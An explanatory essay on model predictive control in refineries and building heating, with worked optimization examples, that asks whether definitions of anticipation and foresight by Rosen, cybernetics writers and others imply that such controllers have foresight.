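# Model predictive control and the question of what counts as foresight

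## The thermostat problem and the predictive controller

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer uses a model of a physical process to predict the results of various possible sequences of actions. It picks the best sequence, carries out the first step, and then starts over with fresh measurements. Refineries and chemical plants have used MPC since the 1980s, and some buildings now use it for heating. This ordinary industrial software poses a problem for philosophers because several well-known definitions of anticipation, and some definitions of agency, require little more than a model that predicts events and an action that depends on its predictions. Read literally, those definitions imply that the software running a refinery has foresight.

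Suppose a room is at 20 °C in the early evening, the temperature its occupants want, and the weather service forecasts −15 °C for the night. The heating controller turns the heat up early, and the room drifts a little above 20 °C while the air outside is still mild. Someone who knew about the forecast would naturally say that the controller saw the cold coming. Is that true, or is it just a convenient description?

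Predictive controllers already heat real buildings. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house in a cold climate* (Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran in an occupied house in Indiana during the winter of 2023. Every hour, a desktop computer read the latest measurements, downloaded a weather forecast, planned the indoor temperature for the next 24 hours and sent the first planned value to the thermostat. The house had a heat pump, with electric heating elements as a costly backup for when the pump could not keep up. The controller sometimes preheated the house before a cold spell that would otherwise have required the backup, but much of the energy saving came from letting the house cool at night and warming it gradually in the morning. The technique is also in commercial use. *Bayesian LSTM for indoor temperature modeling*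 (Hannula, Häkkinen and colleagues, 2025) describes an MPC system that runs in nearly 4,000 centrally heated buildings.

### Plant, input, disturbance

Control engineers call the physical process the *plant*. In Indiana, the plant is the heating equipment and the house, including its air, walls and furniture. The *controller* is the device or program that reads measurements from the plant and sets the plant's *inputs*, which are the quantities the controller can choose, such as heating power or a valve position. A *setpoint* is the value at which a measured quantity should stay, here 20 °C. A *disturbance* is anything that affects the plant but that the controller does not set, such as the weather, sunshine through the windows, body heat or an oven.

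The model that Pergantis and colleagues fitted to the house has all of these in one line:

$$T_{\text{next}} = 0.8\,T_{\text{now}} + 0.2\,[\theta + R\,(Q_c + Q_e)]$$

$T$ is the indoor temperature, now and an hour from now. $\theta$ is the temperature the house would drift towards without any source of heat, a weighted average of the temperatures of the outdoor air and the slow-changing core of the walls and floors. The controller sets only the heating power, $Q_c$; $Q_e$ is the heat from sun, people and appliances. $R$, about 0.7 °C per kilowatt, converts heat into degrees. With 20 °C inside, −10 °C outside and no heat from any source, the formula gives about 18 °C an hour later.

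*Feedback* is control that acts on a measured error, the gap between the setpoint and the measured value. A household thermostat, for example, starts the furnace when the room falls below 20 °C. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of UC Santa Barbara lecture slides on process control, notes that feedback requires very little knowledge of the plant and works whatever the source of the disturbance. Its main defect, according to the slides, is that it does nothing until an error has appeared, so it cannot hold the plant exactly at the setpoint while disturbances keep arriving.

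*Feedforward* control responds directly to a disturbance, before it has changed the measured quantity. The slides give the example of a steam boiler, where a feedback controller adds water once the level in the drum has dropped, whereas a feedforward controller measures how fast steam is leaving and adds water to match. This requires at least a crude model of how the level responds to steam and water, and the control is only as good as the model. Engineers therefore usually combine the two, using feedback to correct the model's errors. Old central heating often lacked that correction. According to Hannula and colleagues, a traditional system sets the temperature of the radiator water from the outdoor temperature by a fixed curve, without measuring the temperature of the rooms.

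A controller can measure a disturbance and still respond too late to counteract it. If the radiators take time to warm the room but the cold affects it immediately, the formula for the perfect feedforward controller contains a negative time delay, as a worked example from UC Santa Barbara shows. The controller would have to respond to a disturbance before it happened, which no physical device can do. A forecast is the nearest substitute, since it allows the heating to start before the outdoor thermometer registers anything. The Indiana controller uses the forecast as feedforward and the hourly measurements as feedback.

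### Prediction as a kind of purpose

The best-known attempt to connect such machinery with purpose is older than MPC. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a single scheme for classifying the behavior of animals and machines. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device extrapolated from tracking data to where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

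They looked only at an object's outputs and how these relate to its inputs, and ignored its internal structure. They then divided behavior four times, with each later division splitting one part of the previous one.

| Kind of behavior | What qualifies | An example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object itself supplies the energy of its output | A target-seeking torpedo | A thrown stone |
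| Purposeful | One may interpret the behavior as directed to a goal | The same torpedo | A clock, a roulette wheel |
| Feedback | Signals from the goal correct the behavior while it is under way | A machine that steers towards a moving light | A snake's strike, too fast to correct |
| Predictive | The behavior is directed at an extrapolated future state | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail |

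On this account, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way, and its maker had a purpose, but its behavior is not purposeful because its hands are not moving toward any final condition.

The most important example here is the cat, which runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba merely follows the source to which it reacts. Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked predictions by *order*. The cat needs first-order prediction because it extrapolates only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target needs second-order prediction because they must also predict the stone's path, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested, rather speculatively, that human beings may differ from other mammals partly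 in the order of prediction they can reach.

The heating controller fits this scheme easily. Its behavior is active, aimed at a temperature, corrected by feedback and predictive. The prediction is arguably second-order, since both the weather and the temperature of the house have a course to extrapolate, although the weather service extrapolates the weather. It is less clear how much the classification means, partly because Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked in passing in 1943 that predictive machines were easy to find. The method also ignores internal structure, so "predictive" describes the cat's route and leaves open what, if anything, goes on in the cat.

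### The thermostat problem

Rosenblueth and colleagues used the torpedo as their example of a purposeful machine, but a thermostat also fits. It has a final condition (the room at 20 °C), and the remaining error controls what it does. So if being controlled by feedback towards a goal is enough for purpose, a thermostat has a purpose. This is the thermostat problem, and it is a problem for anyone who hoped that purpose would distinguish people and animals from mere mechanisms. Rosenblueth and colleagues would not have minded, since they wanted one analysis for both machines and organisms.

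Agency raises the same difficulty. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* from Daniel Dennett's puzzle about what principle decides whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. They take four conditions from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its actions to those goals. A thermostat arguably meets all four. But they add that one can describe *any* system with outputs as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output has the "goal" of giving that output, and a rock has the "goal" of rolling downhill. They conclude that agency depends on a frame of reference, which includes an arbitrary choice of what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal.

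"Arbitrary" seems too strong. One standard may be better than the others even if several are possible, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose among them. The feedback definition is generous, but it captures a real difference between a working thermostat and a broken one, because only the working one changes its output as the error changes. The complaint is that responding to error in this way is too little to be called "purpose".

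A thermostat has a sensor and a threshold, but nothing in it represents tonight's weather or the room's temperature at midnight. A cat presumably can represent something of the kind, so the thermostat may lack foresight because it has no internal model that predicts events. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made such a model the defining feature of what he called an anticipatory system. An MPC controller also has one, so this criterion would not exclude a household heating system that runs on MPC software.

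### Acting early without a model

Looking for behavior that comes before the event it suits, without considering whether the system has a model, is not enough to identify foresight. Old mechanical thermostats show why. Their sensor is usually a strip or coil of two bonded metals that bends as it warms, opening and closing a switch. In the plain version, according to the patent *Thermostat system*, the metal inside the furnace is still hot after the switch cuts the furnace off, and it keeps heating the room past the setpoint.

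Manufacturers solved this with a part called the heat anticipator. The National Bureau of Standards' 1983 report *Low-Voltage Room Thermostat Performance* describes it as usually a small resistive heater that warms the sensor locally. When the room is cold, the switch closes, which starts the furnace and sends current through the small heater. The sensor gets warmer than the air around it, so it reaches the switch-off temperature before the room does. The furnace stops early, and its leftover heat warms the room the rest of the way. The system switches on and off more often, and the room temperature varies less.

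From outside, this looks like prediction, because the furnace stops while the room is still too cool, and stopping is right only because more heat is on its way. On a strictly behavioral test, the thermostat could well count as predictive, like the cat. Its mechanism is only a warm wire next to a metal coil. To simulate such a thermostat, the National Bureau of Standards needed four numbers besides the setpoint, none of which describes the furnace or the house. Two describe the sensor and its switch, and the other two describe how quickly and how much the anticipator warms the sensor.

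An installer can usually adjust the anticipator to suit the heating circuit, but the knowledge behind that setting is the installer's. If someone installs a furnace that stores no heat, the thermostat will keep shutting it off early, even though this is no longer necessary, until somebody readjusts the anticipator. The Indiana controller, by contrast, can change its plan within an hour when the forecast changes.

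### Foresight and cheap criteria

*Anticipation*, in a loose sense, is any adjustment to something that has not happened yet, and the heat anticipator does this. Some writers use the word more strictly and require a predictive model. *Foresight* is the capacity to act now in light of represented future outcomes, where "represented" means that something in the system stands for those outcomes. Nothing in the heat anticipator stands for future outcomes, but the heating controller stores a planned temperature for each of the next 24 hours, and these numbers at least look like representations. People disagree about whether they really represent anything and whether foresight requires more than this.

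A *purpose* is an end that a system acts to achieve. The occupants want the room at 20 °C, and the controller works to keep it there, but this leaves open whether the controller has a purpose of its own or only serves theirs. That question is separate from whether it has foresight. A system might represent the future accurately without having ends of its own, and if an ordinary thermostat has a purpose, it has one without foresight.

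An *undemanding criterion* is a condition that someone offers as sufficient for foresight and that simple engineered systems already meet. "Contains a model and acts on its predictions" is an example, if the heating controller does what it seems to do. If the criterion is sufficient and the controller meets it, the controller has foresight. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd can reply that the criterion is too weak, or that the controller doesn't really predict anything. Anyone who finds both replies unconvincing has to accept that the heating controllers in several thousand buildings have foresight.

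If a simple device meets a definition of foresight, its simplicity alone doesn't show whether the definition is wrong or foresight takes less than we thought. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes produced a plucked chicken, and everyone concluded that the definition was wrong. But when mechanical calculators appeared, people concluded that adding takes less than they had thought, and hardly anyone denied that the machines were really adding.

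## How model predictive control works

We need to know what a heating controller computes to decide whether it predicts in the same sense that a calculator adds. An MPC controller repeats one calculation, typically every minute in a refinery and every 15 minutes to an hour in a building. Each calculation has five steps.

1. The controller estimates the present *state* of the plant, which is the set of numbers the model needs as its starting point. Sensors supply some of them directly. The controller has to infer others, such as the temperature deep inside a wall.
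2. Starting from that state and a forecast of the disturbances, it uses the model to predict what would happen under a sequence of inputs. The prediction covers a fixed stretch of future time called the *horizon*.
3. It finds the sequence with the lowest cost. A formula called the *objective function* gives each predicted course of events a cost, and *constraints* rule out some sequences altogether, such as those that would open a valve further than it goes.
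4. It applies the first input of the best sequence and discards the rest.
5. At the next sampling time, it moves the horizon one step further into the future and returns to step 1 with fresh measurements.

Steps 2 and 3 are usually a single calculation. As *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains for home heating and cooling, the model enters the optimization as a constraint that links inputs to the states they produce. The solver finds the best inputs and the predicted states together, so the software doesn't have to simulate candidate plans one by one and compare the results.

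A model predictive controller plans dozens of moves but makes only the first before planning again. Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*, explain that a controller that carried out its whole plan would ignore every measurement that arrived in the meantime. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) describes a version that does carry out its whole plan. It plans a building's temperatures once a day, so that a human operator can check the schedule before it takes effect. This should work well if price forecasts rarely change, the measurements contain little noise and the equipment follows the schedule closely. Otherwise, planning again at every step will probably work better.

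### The optimization problem

For a plant with one controlled quantity and one input, the problem that the controller solves in each round looks like this:

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \; J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q\,(x_i - r_i)^2 + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} s\,u_i^2$$

subject to

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, d_i), \qquad x_{\min} \le x_i \le x_{\max}, \qquad u_{\min} \le u_i \le u_{\max}$$

The subscript $i$ counts steps from the present, so $x_0$ is the current state and $x_1$ is the predicted state one step later. At step $i$, $u_i$ is the planned input, $d_i$ is the forecast disturbance and $r_i$ is the setpoint. The model $f$ computes the next state from a state, an input and a disturbance. The horizon is $N$ steps long.

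$J$ is the objective function. Its first sum penalizes every predicted deviation from the setpoint, and its second sum penalizes use of the input, since heating costs money. The weights $q$ and $s$ set how much a degree of discomfort counts relative to a unit of heat. Because the deviations are squared, one deviation of two degrees adds as much to $J$ as four deviations of one degree. The second line contains the model and the limits on states and inputs.

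Industrial controllers often use a longer formula. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, give a general version with two further terms, though it only approximately fits the commercial products they examined. One term penalizes abrupt changes in the inputs, and about half of the products leave it out. The other penalizes exceeding a limit. This second term is useful because, after a large disturbance, there may be no sequence of inputs that keeps every temperature and pressure within bounds. If all the limits were absolute, the solver would then have no permissible plan. So engineers usually make the limits on inputs *hard* (a valve cannot open beyond fully open) and many limits on measured quantities *soft*, meaning that the controller may exceed them, with a penalty for doing so.

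Many quantities in a refinery have no setpoint. The controller only has to keep the level in a buffer tank, for example, between a lower and an upper limit. According to Seborg and colleagues, this is the usual case in industrial MPC. Quantities such as product quality do have setpoints, which the controller typically gets from a separate economic optimization.

### A cold room

A problem with two steps is small enough to solve by hand. Let $x$ be the temperature error, the room's temperature minus the setpoint, so that −5 means five degrees too cold. The room obeys

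$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k)$$

where $k$ numbers the time steps, $u$ is the heating, in degrees of warming per step, and $d$ is the disturbance in the same units. This room is simpler than the Indiana house because it keeps all the heat it gets, except for what $d$ takes away. The horizon is two steps, both weights are 1, and the setpoint is an error of zero, so the cost is

$$J = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + u_0^2 + u_1^2$$

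In case A, the room starts five degrees too cold and no disturbance is on its way. The easiest way to find the best plan is to start from the end. Whatever $x_1$ turns out to be, the second input affects only $x_2^2 + u_1^2$, which equals $(x_1 + u_1)^2 + u_1^2$. This is smallest when $u_1 = -x_1/2$. In other words, the last heating step should remove half the remaining error. Doing so costs $x_1^2/2$, and the whole problem shrinks to

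$$J = \tfrac{3}{2}x_1^2 + u_0^2 = \tfrac{3}{2}(u_0 - 5)^2 + u_0^2$$

Setting the derivative, $3(u_0 - 5) + 2u_0$, to zero gives $u_0 = 3$. The predicted error after one step is then −2, the second input is 1, and the final predicted error is −1. The objective being minimized is 4 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 15 for this plan, compared with 25 for removing the whole error at once and 50 for doing nothing. The best plan leaves the room slightly cold because, with these weights, removing the last degree of error would increase the heating penalty by more than it would reduce the error penalty.

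The controller applies the 3 and discards the 1. Suppose the error is then −2, exactly as the model predicted. The new calculation gives 1.2 followed by 0.4, rather than the planned 1, because the horizon has moved. Heat supplied now reduces the error at two future steps, whereas in the old plan it would have reduced the error at only one. An MPC controller plans later inputs in order to choose a good first one, and it may never apply them, even if its model is perfect.

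### A cold night

Case B is the evening scene in miniature. The room is at the setpoint, so $x_0 = 0$. Nothing disturbs it during the first step, but the forecast for the second is a loss of four degrees: $d_0 = 0$ and $d_1 = -4$. The predicted errors are therefore

$$x_1 = u_0, \qquad x_2 = u_0 + u_1 - 4$$

Working backwards again, we find that the best second input is half of the remaining temperature gap, $u_1 = (4 - u_0)/2$. That leaves $J = 2u_0^2 + (4 - u_0)^2/2$, which is smallest at $u_0 = 0.8$. The second input is then 1.6. The controller heats the room before it needs heat, which causes an error of 0.8 degrees that waiting would have avoided.

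| Plan | First input | Second input | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 16 |
| Wait, then replace all the lost heat | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Wait, then replace half | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| Start early | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 6.4 |
| Supply all the heat in advance | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 32 |

The first row is what a pure feedback controller would do, since the measured error stays at zero until the cold has arrived. The third row is the best plan that involves waiting, and also what an MPC controller with a one-step horizon would do. At the first step, its prediction would end before the cold arrives, so it would leave the heating off. At the second, it would minimize $(u - 4)^2 + u^2$ and apply 2. Looking one step further ahead therefore reduces the objective from 8 to 6.4.

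Whether the controller starts early also depends on the objective function. Because the errors and inputs are squared, spreading discomfort and heating over two steps gives a lower total than concentrating them in one. If the objective were instead the sum of the absolute values of the errors and inputs, every degree of early heating would increase the total, and the controller would wait, even with the same model and forecast.

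Constraints can have the opposite effect. If the heater can deliver at most 1 per step, the planned 1.6 is impossible and the best plan becomes 1, then 1. The controller heats more at the start because it won't be able to heat enough later. The Indiana controller preheated the house before some cold spells for a similar reason.

The forecast can be wrong. After the first step, the room is 0.8 degrees too warm. If the weather service now withdraws its forecast of a cold front, the formula without constraints gives an input of −0.48, which means cooling. A heater can't cool, so with the constraint $u \ge 0$ the controller applies zero. The occupants have a slightly warm room and have paid for heat they didn't need.

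### Where the model comes from

The model was given in these examples, but refinery engineers have to obtain one. Most companies do this by testing the plant. They seldom derive the model from physical principles because process units differ so much from one another that modeling each one this way is hard to justify economically, as Qin and Badgwell explain.

In a *step test*, engineers change one input abruptly, hold it at the new value and record how the measured quantities respond. According to Qin and Badgwell, the test usually runs around the clock with engineers watching, and it can take five to 15 days. The engineers step each input eight to 15 times, and operators may intervene if something becomes dangerous. A program then fits the model to the recordings, generally by choosing the parameters that minimize the squared differences between the model's output and the measured output.

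The result can be as simple as a list of numbers. Seborg and colleagues give an example in which someone raises an input by one unit. For three minutes nothing happens. After four minutes the output has risen by 0.32, after ten by 1.86, after 30 by 4.17 and after 80 by 4.97, close to its final value of 5. The list of these values, one for each minute, is the *step response*, and it is all the controller needs to make predictions:

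$$\hat{y}(k+1) = \sum_{i=1}^{79} S_i\,\Delta u(k+1-i) + S_{80}\,u(k-79)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output, $S_i$ is the response $i$ minutes after a one-unit step, and $\Delta u$ is the change in the input at a given minute. The formula adds up the delayed effects of all earlier changes, and its last term covers those whose effects have already settled. If an operator raises the input by one unit now and by another unit ten minutes later, the predicted rise 20 minutes from now is $S_{20} + S_{10}$, or 3.39 + 1.86 = 5.25. Predictions further ahead work the same way, with the planned changes included in the sum.

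A larger plant needs a list for each input-output pair. Seborg and colleagues show the twelve response curves of a distillation column with three inputs and four outputs, each covering 120 minutes. The numbers contain nothing about boiling or vapor, so nobody could tell from them alone that they describe a distillation column. Such a model is reliable only within the range of conditions that the test covered. Some products instead use models derived from mass and energy balances, which cost more to develop but hold over a much wider range.

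For a building, ordinary operating data may be enough to fit the model. In the simulations for *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026), the model computes the next room temperature from the six most recent temperatures and six values of the heating power. The software first fits the model to five or ten days of data recorded while a simple on-off controller ran the heating, then refits it every hour. A typical refinery model, by contrast, stays unchanged until engineers decide to test the plant again.

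### Correcting the predictions

No model is exact, and no forecast covers every disturbance. The controller therefore compares what it predicted for the present moment with what the sensors now measure. Most of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey deal with the difference in the simplest possible way. They compute

$$b_k = y_k^{\text{measured}} - y_k^{\text{predicted}}$$

and add $b_k$, the *bias*, to every prediction in the next round. If the model predicted 20 °C and the thermometer reads 19.4 °C, the controller lowers all its predictions by 0.6 degrees. The model itself stays the same.

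Seborg and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated plant with a deliberately bad model. A one-unit input eventually raises the true plant's output by 5, but the model predicts a rise of only 4 and responds too slowly. A disturbance that the model doesn't include adds another 0.75. They compared predictions made 15 minutes ahead with the actual output. Without the correction, the predictions level off at about 4 while the output approaches 5.75. With it, the predictions catch up, but late, because a prediction made before the disturbance has shown up in the measurements can't include it.

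This repair assumes that whatever caused the error will keep shifting the output by the same amount. In case A, if somebody opens a window during the first step and the room is at −3 instead of the predicted −2, the bias is −1. Adding this bias to every prediction assumes that the total loss will stay at one degree, and the new plan starts with a heating of 1.8. If the window stays open and the room loses another degree at every step, the assumption fails each time, and the room settles about 1.7 degrees below the setpoint. If the controller instead modeled the missing degree as a continuing disturbance, with $d = -1$ at every future step, it would apply a heating of 2.6, and the room would settle only about 0.3 degrees below the setpoint.

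Qin and Badgwell criticize industrial products for this weakness. The bias method is slow to counteract disturbances that act on the plant in the same way as an input, and it fails on plants that accumulate whatever goes into them, like the room in the example. They recommend the *Kalman filter*, a method from the early 1960s that estimates the state by combining the model's prediction with the new measurement, weighting each by how noisy the plant and the sensors are. Engineers can have it estimate a lasting disturbance too. At the time of the survey, only two of the products used the filter.

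Some controllers can also run for a while without correction. If a less critical sensor fails, two of the leading products in the survey continue by using the model's prediction in place of the missing measurement. They switch off if a critical sensor fails.

### How far ahead, and how often

The right horizon depends on how long the plant takes to settle after a change. Seborg and colleagues advise choosing the sampling period so that the step response has between 30 and 120 values, and planning roughly five to 20 moves. The horizon should then be the length of the step response plus the number of planned moves, so that even the last move has time to take full effect within it. Refinery controllers run about once a minute, so a distillation column that takes two hours to settle needs a horizon of a little over two hours.

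Building controllers plan further ahead and in longer steps, because buildings respond more slowly and the weather and electricity prices follow a daily cycle. The controller in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets* plans 12 hours ahead in 15-minute steps, 48 in all. The Indiana controller planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps.

Computing time is rarely a problem at this pace. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a building controller with 15-minute steps needed about four seconds per step on one processor core. Its problem is harder than the two-step example because it contains a yes-or-no variable for each step of the horizon, and the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 48 variables there would be about 280 trillion combinations. Good solvers avoid examining most of them, but this one also had a limit of two seconds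 per run, after which it returned the best plan it had found so far. In descriptions of MPC, "optimal" sometimes means only the best plan found within such a limit.

### From refineries to apartment blocks

Several people had the idea of repeated planning before anyone used it in a factory. Qin and Badgwell trace it to a 1963 paper by Propoi and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, who described measuring the state, quickly computing a whole sequence of inputs, using only the first portion and then measuring again. A powerful method of optimal control existed in the 1960s, based on Rudolf Kalman's work, but it generally ignored constraints. That made it unattractive to refineries, where a unit is often most profitable when it runs at several of its limits at once. Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered even more, because many control engineers in the industry either had never come across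 the theory or thought it impractical.

Industry then developed its own version twice. Jacques Richalet and colleagues presented one version at a conference in 1976 and published it in a journal in 1978. They had used it on a refinery's distillation column, a power plant's steam generator and a plant that made PVC. The refinery column earned an extra $150,000 a year because the controller could draw off more of the lighter product. They pointed out that steadier control makes money mainly because a plant that fluctuates less can run closer to its limits without crossing them.

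Meanwhile, engineers at Shell Oil had developed *dynamic matrix control*, which they first applied in 1973. Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker presented it at conferences in 1979 and 1980, with results from a furnace where the controller responded to changes in the temperature of the incoming material better than conventional equipment did. The early programs handled constraints in improvised ways. In 1983, Cutler and other Shell engineers described a version that included the constraints directly in the optimization, as in the formula above, using a standard mathematical form that existing software could solve. Most of the vendors that Qin and Badgwell later surveyed date their first applications to the mid-1980s.

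By 1999, those vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as five years earlier. About two thirds of those the survey classified by industry were in oil refining, and most of the rest were in petrochemicals and other chemicals. The largest controller had 603 outputs and 283 inputs and ran a plant producing olefins, the raw materials of many plastics. The largest from Honeywell, a competing vendor, had 225 outputs and 85 inputs. The total is only a rough guide, since each vendor decided what to count as one application. It could be an entire chemical plant or an engine controller that a car manufacturer had installed in thousands of vehicles. The survey also left out many systems that companies had set up themselves.

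More recent figures are patchier. Yokogawa's *Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry* claims that almost all major refinery and petrochemical units now have MPC. Yokogawa sells such systems, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits the growth that Qin and Badgwell recorded. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* (2026) reports that advanced process control saves Romania's largest refinery over $2.5 million a year. This is at best indirect evidence about MPC, which is only one kind of advanced process control, though the most common according to Yokogawa.

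Much of the record on model predictive control in buildings is still research. In *From theory to practice*, Saloux, Candanedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed trials in real buildings, most with less than 10,000 square meters of floor space, and found that the tests lasted 41 days on average. But Hannula and colleagues describe a commercial system used in nearly 4,000 buildings. That is not far below the number of applications Qin and Badgwell counted across all industries in 1999, although controlling an apartment block involves far fewer valves than controlling an industrial site such as an olefins plant.

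## Definitions of anticipation that the controller satisfies

Robert Rosen's definition of anticipatory systems describes an MPC controller almost perfectly. In *Anticipatory Systems*, written in 1979 and first published in 1985, Rosen (2012) wrote that, strictly speaking, a system is anticipatory if its present change of state depends on future circumstances. Science has no room for such systems, because a cause cannot come after its effect, yet organisms regularly act in ways that suit what is about to happen. Rosen's explanation was that organisms contain models, whose predictions exist in the present even though they are about the future. A system with a good model can therefore behave much as if the future were affecting it.

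### Rosen's definition, clause by clause

*Anticipatory Mobile Computing* (Pejovic and Musolesi, 2014), a survey of phone software that predicts its user's situation, quotes Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system as "a system containing a predictive model of itself and/or its environment". The model lets the system change state at one moment "in accord with the model's predictions pertaining to a later instant".

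Rosen's definition requires a system to contain a predictive model. The Indiana controller literally contains one, the one-line formula that Pergantis and colleagues fitted to the house. The weather service runs the weather model, but Rosen's definition doesn't require the system to contain every model that contributes to a prediction.

The model describes the system's environment if the system is only the computer, and part of the system itself if the system is the whole heated house, including the computer. The definition's "and/or" covers both cases. The required change of state occurs every hour, when the computer stores a new plan.

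That leaves the words "in accord with". They require the present change to depend on the prediction, and the cold-night example from the previous section shows that it does. If we write $D$ for the forecast loss of heat instead of fixing it at four degrees, the cost to minimize becomes

$$J = 2u_0^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(D - u_0)^2$$

and the best first input is $u_0 = D/5$. With a predicted loss of four degrees, the controller applies 0.8. With ten degrees it applies 2, and with none it leaves the heating off. The thermometer reads the same in all three cases, so only the prediction can explain the difference.

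Pejovic and Musolesi distinguish predictive systems from anticipatory ones. They imagine a phone app that predicts its user's stress from their voice and calendar. The app is predictive if it only reports the prediction, and anticipatory if it also reschedules meetings to keep the stress down. By this standard, the weather service is predictive and the heating controller is anticipatory.

They also quote a broader definition by Butz, Sigaud and Gérard, from 2003, which covers any process or behavior that depends on "predictions, expectations, or beliefs about future" as well as on the past and present. Because of the "or", a system can qualify through predictions alone. Taken literally, the contrast with the past and present is misleading, since every prediction is a present state computed from earlier ones. Butz and colleagues presumably meant that the behavior depends on the past and present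 by way of a prediction. The heating controller's behavior depends on them in this way.

### What Rosen said about machines

Little in how Rosen set up his definition rules out this use of it, though he might have disliked it. In the preface he said he was interested in the general properties of model-based behavior, "irrespective of how the model is generated" and even of whether the model is any good. So it doesn't matter for his purposes that engineers wrote the controller's model. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, describe anticipatory systems in his sense as feedforward systems, which is also how engineers describe a controller that acts on a forecast.

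Rosen thought that much of biological behavior, perhaps most of it, was model-based, even at the level of molecules. One example he gave was forward activation, in which a substance at the start of a chain of chemical reactions activates an enzyme that works several steps later. A high level of the first substance now means a high level of an intermediate substance soon, so the enzyme is already active when the intermediate arrives. The heat anticipator in an old thermostat works in much the same way. If the enzyme's chemistry contains a model, it is hard to deny that the anticipator's warm wire contains one too.

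Judith Rosen suggests in her preface to the second edition of her father Robert Rosen's book that errors can reveal a model. In western New York, native plants begin to go dormant in August, while tropical plants sold as annuals keep blooming until the first freeze kills them. Their internal models, she says, contain no information about such winters. Growers also make poinsettias flower for Christmas by imitating the conditions that normally precede flowering. A heating controller meets this criterion too, because a false forecast of a cold front can make it heat the house on a mild evening. It recovers better than the plants do, because the next measurement and forecast correct its plan within an hour.

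Some of Rosen's followers nevertheless exclude machines. Soto-Astorga and Letelier list four conditions for a system to be anticipatory:

- It contains a model of another system, and the model leaves out much of that system.
- The model's present state stands for a future state of the other system, so the model has to run faster than real time.
- The anticipatory system acts on the other one through some effector, using the predictions.
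- The model preserves some relevant property of the anticipatory system, for example by preventing its organization from breaking down.

An MPC controller clearly meets all of these except the last. Its model covers a few temperatures and ignores the rest of the house, the computer simulates a day in well under an hour, and the heat pump is the effector. Whether the model preserves a property of the system depends on what the system includes. Heating the house does nothing for the system if that is only the computer, but if the system is the whole house, the model helps to preserve its indoor temperature, though this is much less than preventing an organism from falling apart.

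Soto-Astorga and Letelier conclude that current AI systems only react, because they compute their future states from past ones and contain no model that runs ahead of the world. An MPC controller does contain such a model. The objection about computing from past states would apply to any physical predictor, including an animal, if Rosen was right that no influence comes from the future. They add in a note that no computation can be physically matched to an environment, since the same computation can run on any material. That would exclude the controller, but it isn't one of their four conditions, and it needs an argument, because it isn't obvious why predicting tonight's temperature should depend on the predictor's material.

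Mihai Nadin, in his introduction to the same edition, denies that machines driven by algorithms can anticipate at all. He argues that they need unambiguous representations, whereas living things cope with ambiguity, and that anticipation concerns unique events rather than repeating patterns. The controller does need unambiguous numbers. But tonight's cold front is a unique event, and the controller can prepare for it because it resembles earlier ones in a few respects. A cat that chases a particular mouse for the first time presumably relies on resemblance too. Nadin also says that an anticipatory system has at least two clocks, meaning linked processes on different time scales, and a computer that simulates a day while an hour passes outside meets that condition.

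Outside biology, people seem to have overlooked model predictive controllers rather than excluded them. The abstract of *Neurofuzzy Anticipatory Systems* (1997), which proposes a new kind of intelligent control, credits Rosen with the observation that strategies based on anticipation were "curiously absent" from formal approaches to automatic control. If Rosen did say this, the oversight is understandable, because he finished his manuscript in June 1979, the year in which Cutler and Ramaker first presented Shell's dynamic matrix control at a conference. By 1997, though, refineries had been running commercial MPC for more than a decade. The abstract also calls planning on the basis of anticipations the hallmark of natural intelligence, although controllers on distillation columns already planned this way.

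### Minds and inner environments

The cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo sets a standard that sounds much higher, since it is meant to separate a true mind from a system that merely adapts. He holds that the purpose of a mind is to coordinate with the future, and that a mind can represent what doesn't exist yet, what it can't currently perceive and what it wants. In his view, mental activity begins when an organism produces such representations from within, rather than in response to a present stimulus, and uses them to select and guide its actions.

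At six in the evening, the heating controller has a prediction of the temperature at midnight, which no sensor can measure yet, and a target temperature set by the occupants. It uses both to choose what to do. The phrase "from within" in Pezzulo's definition is harder to apply. A clock starts each round of planning, rather than any particular stimulus, but the planning begins with the latest measurements. If that disqualifies the controller, it also disqualifies a person who looks out of the window before planning a walk. Pezzulo refers to organisms, and a controller isn't one, but excluding it for that reason alone would settle the question by choice of words.

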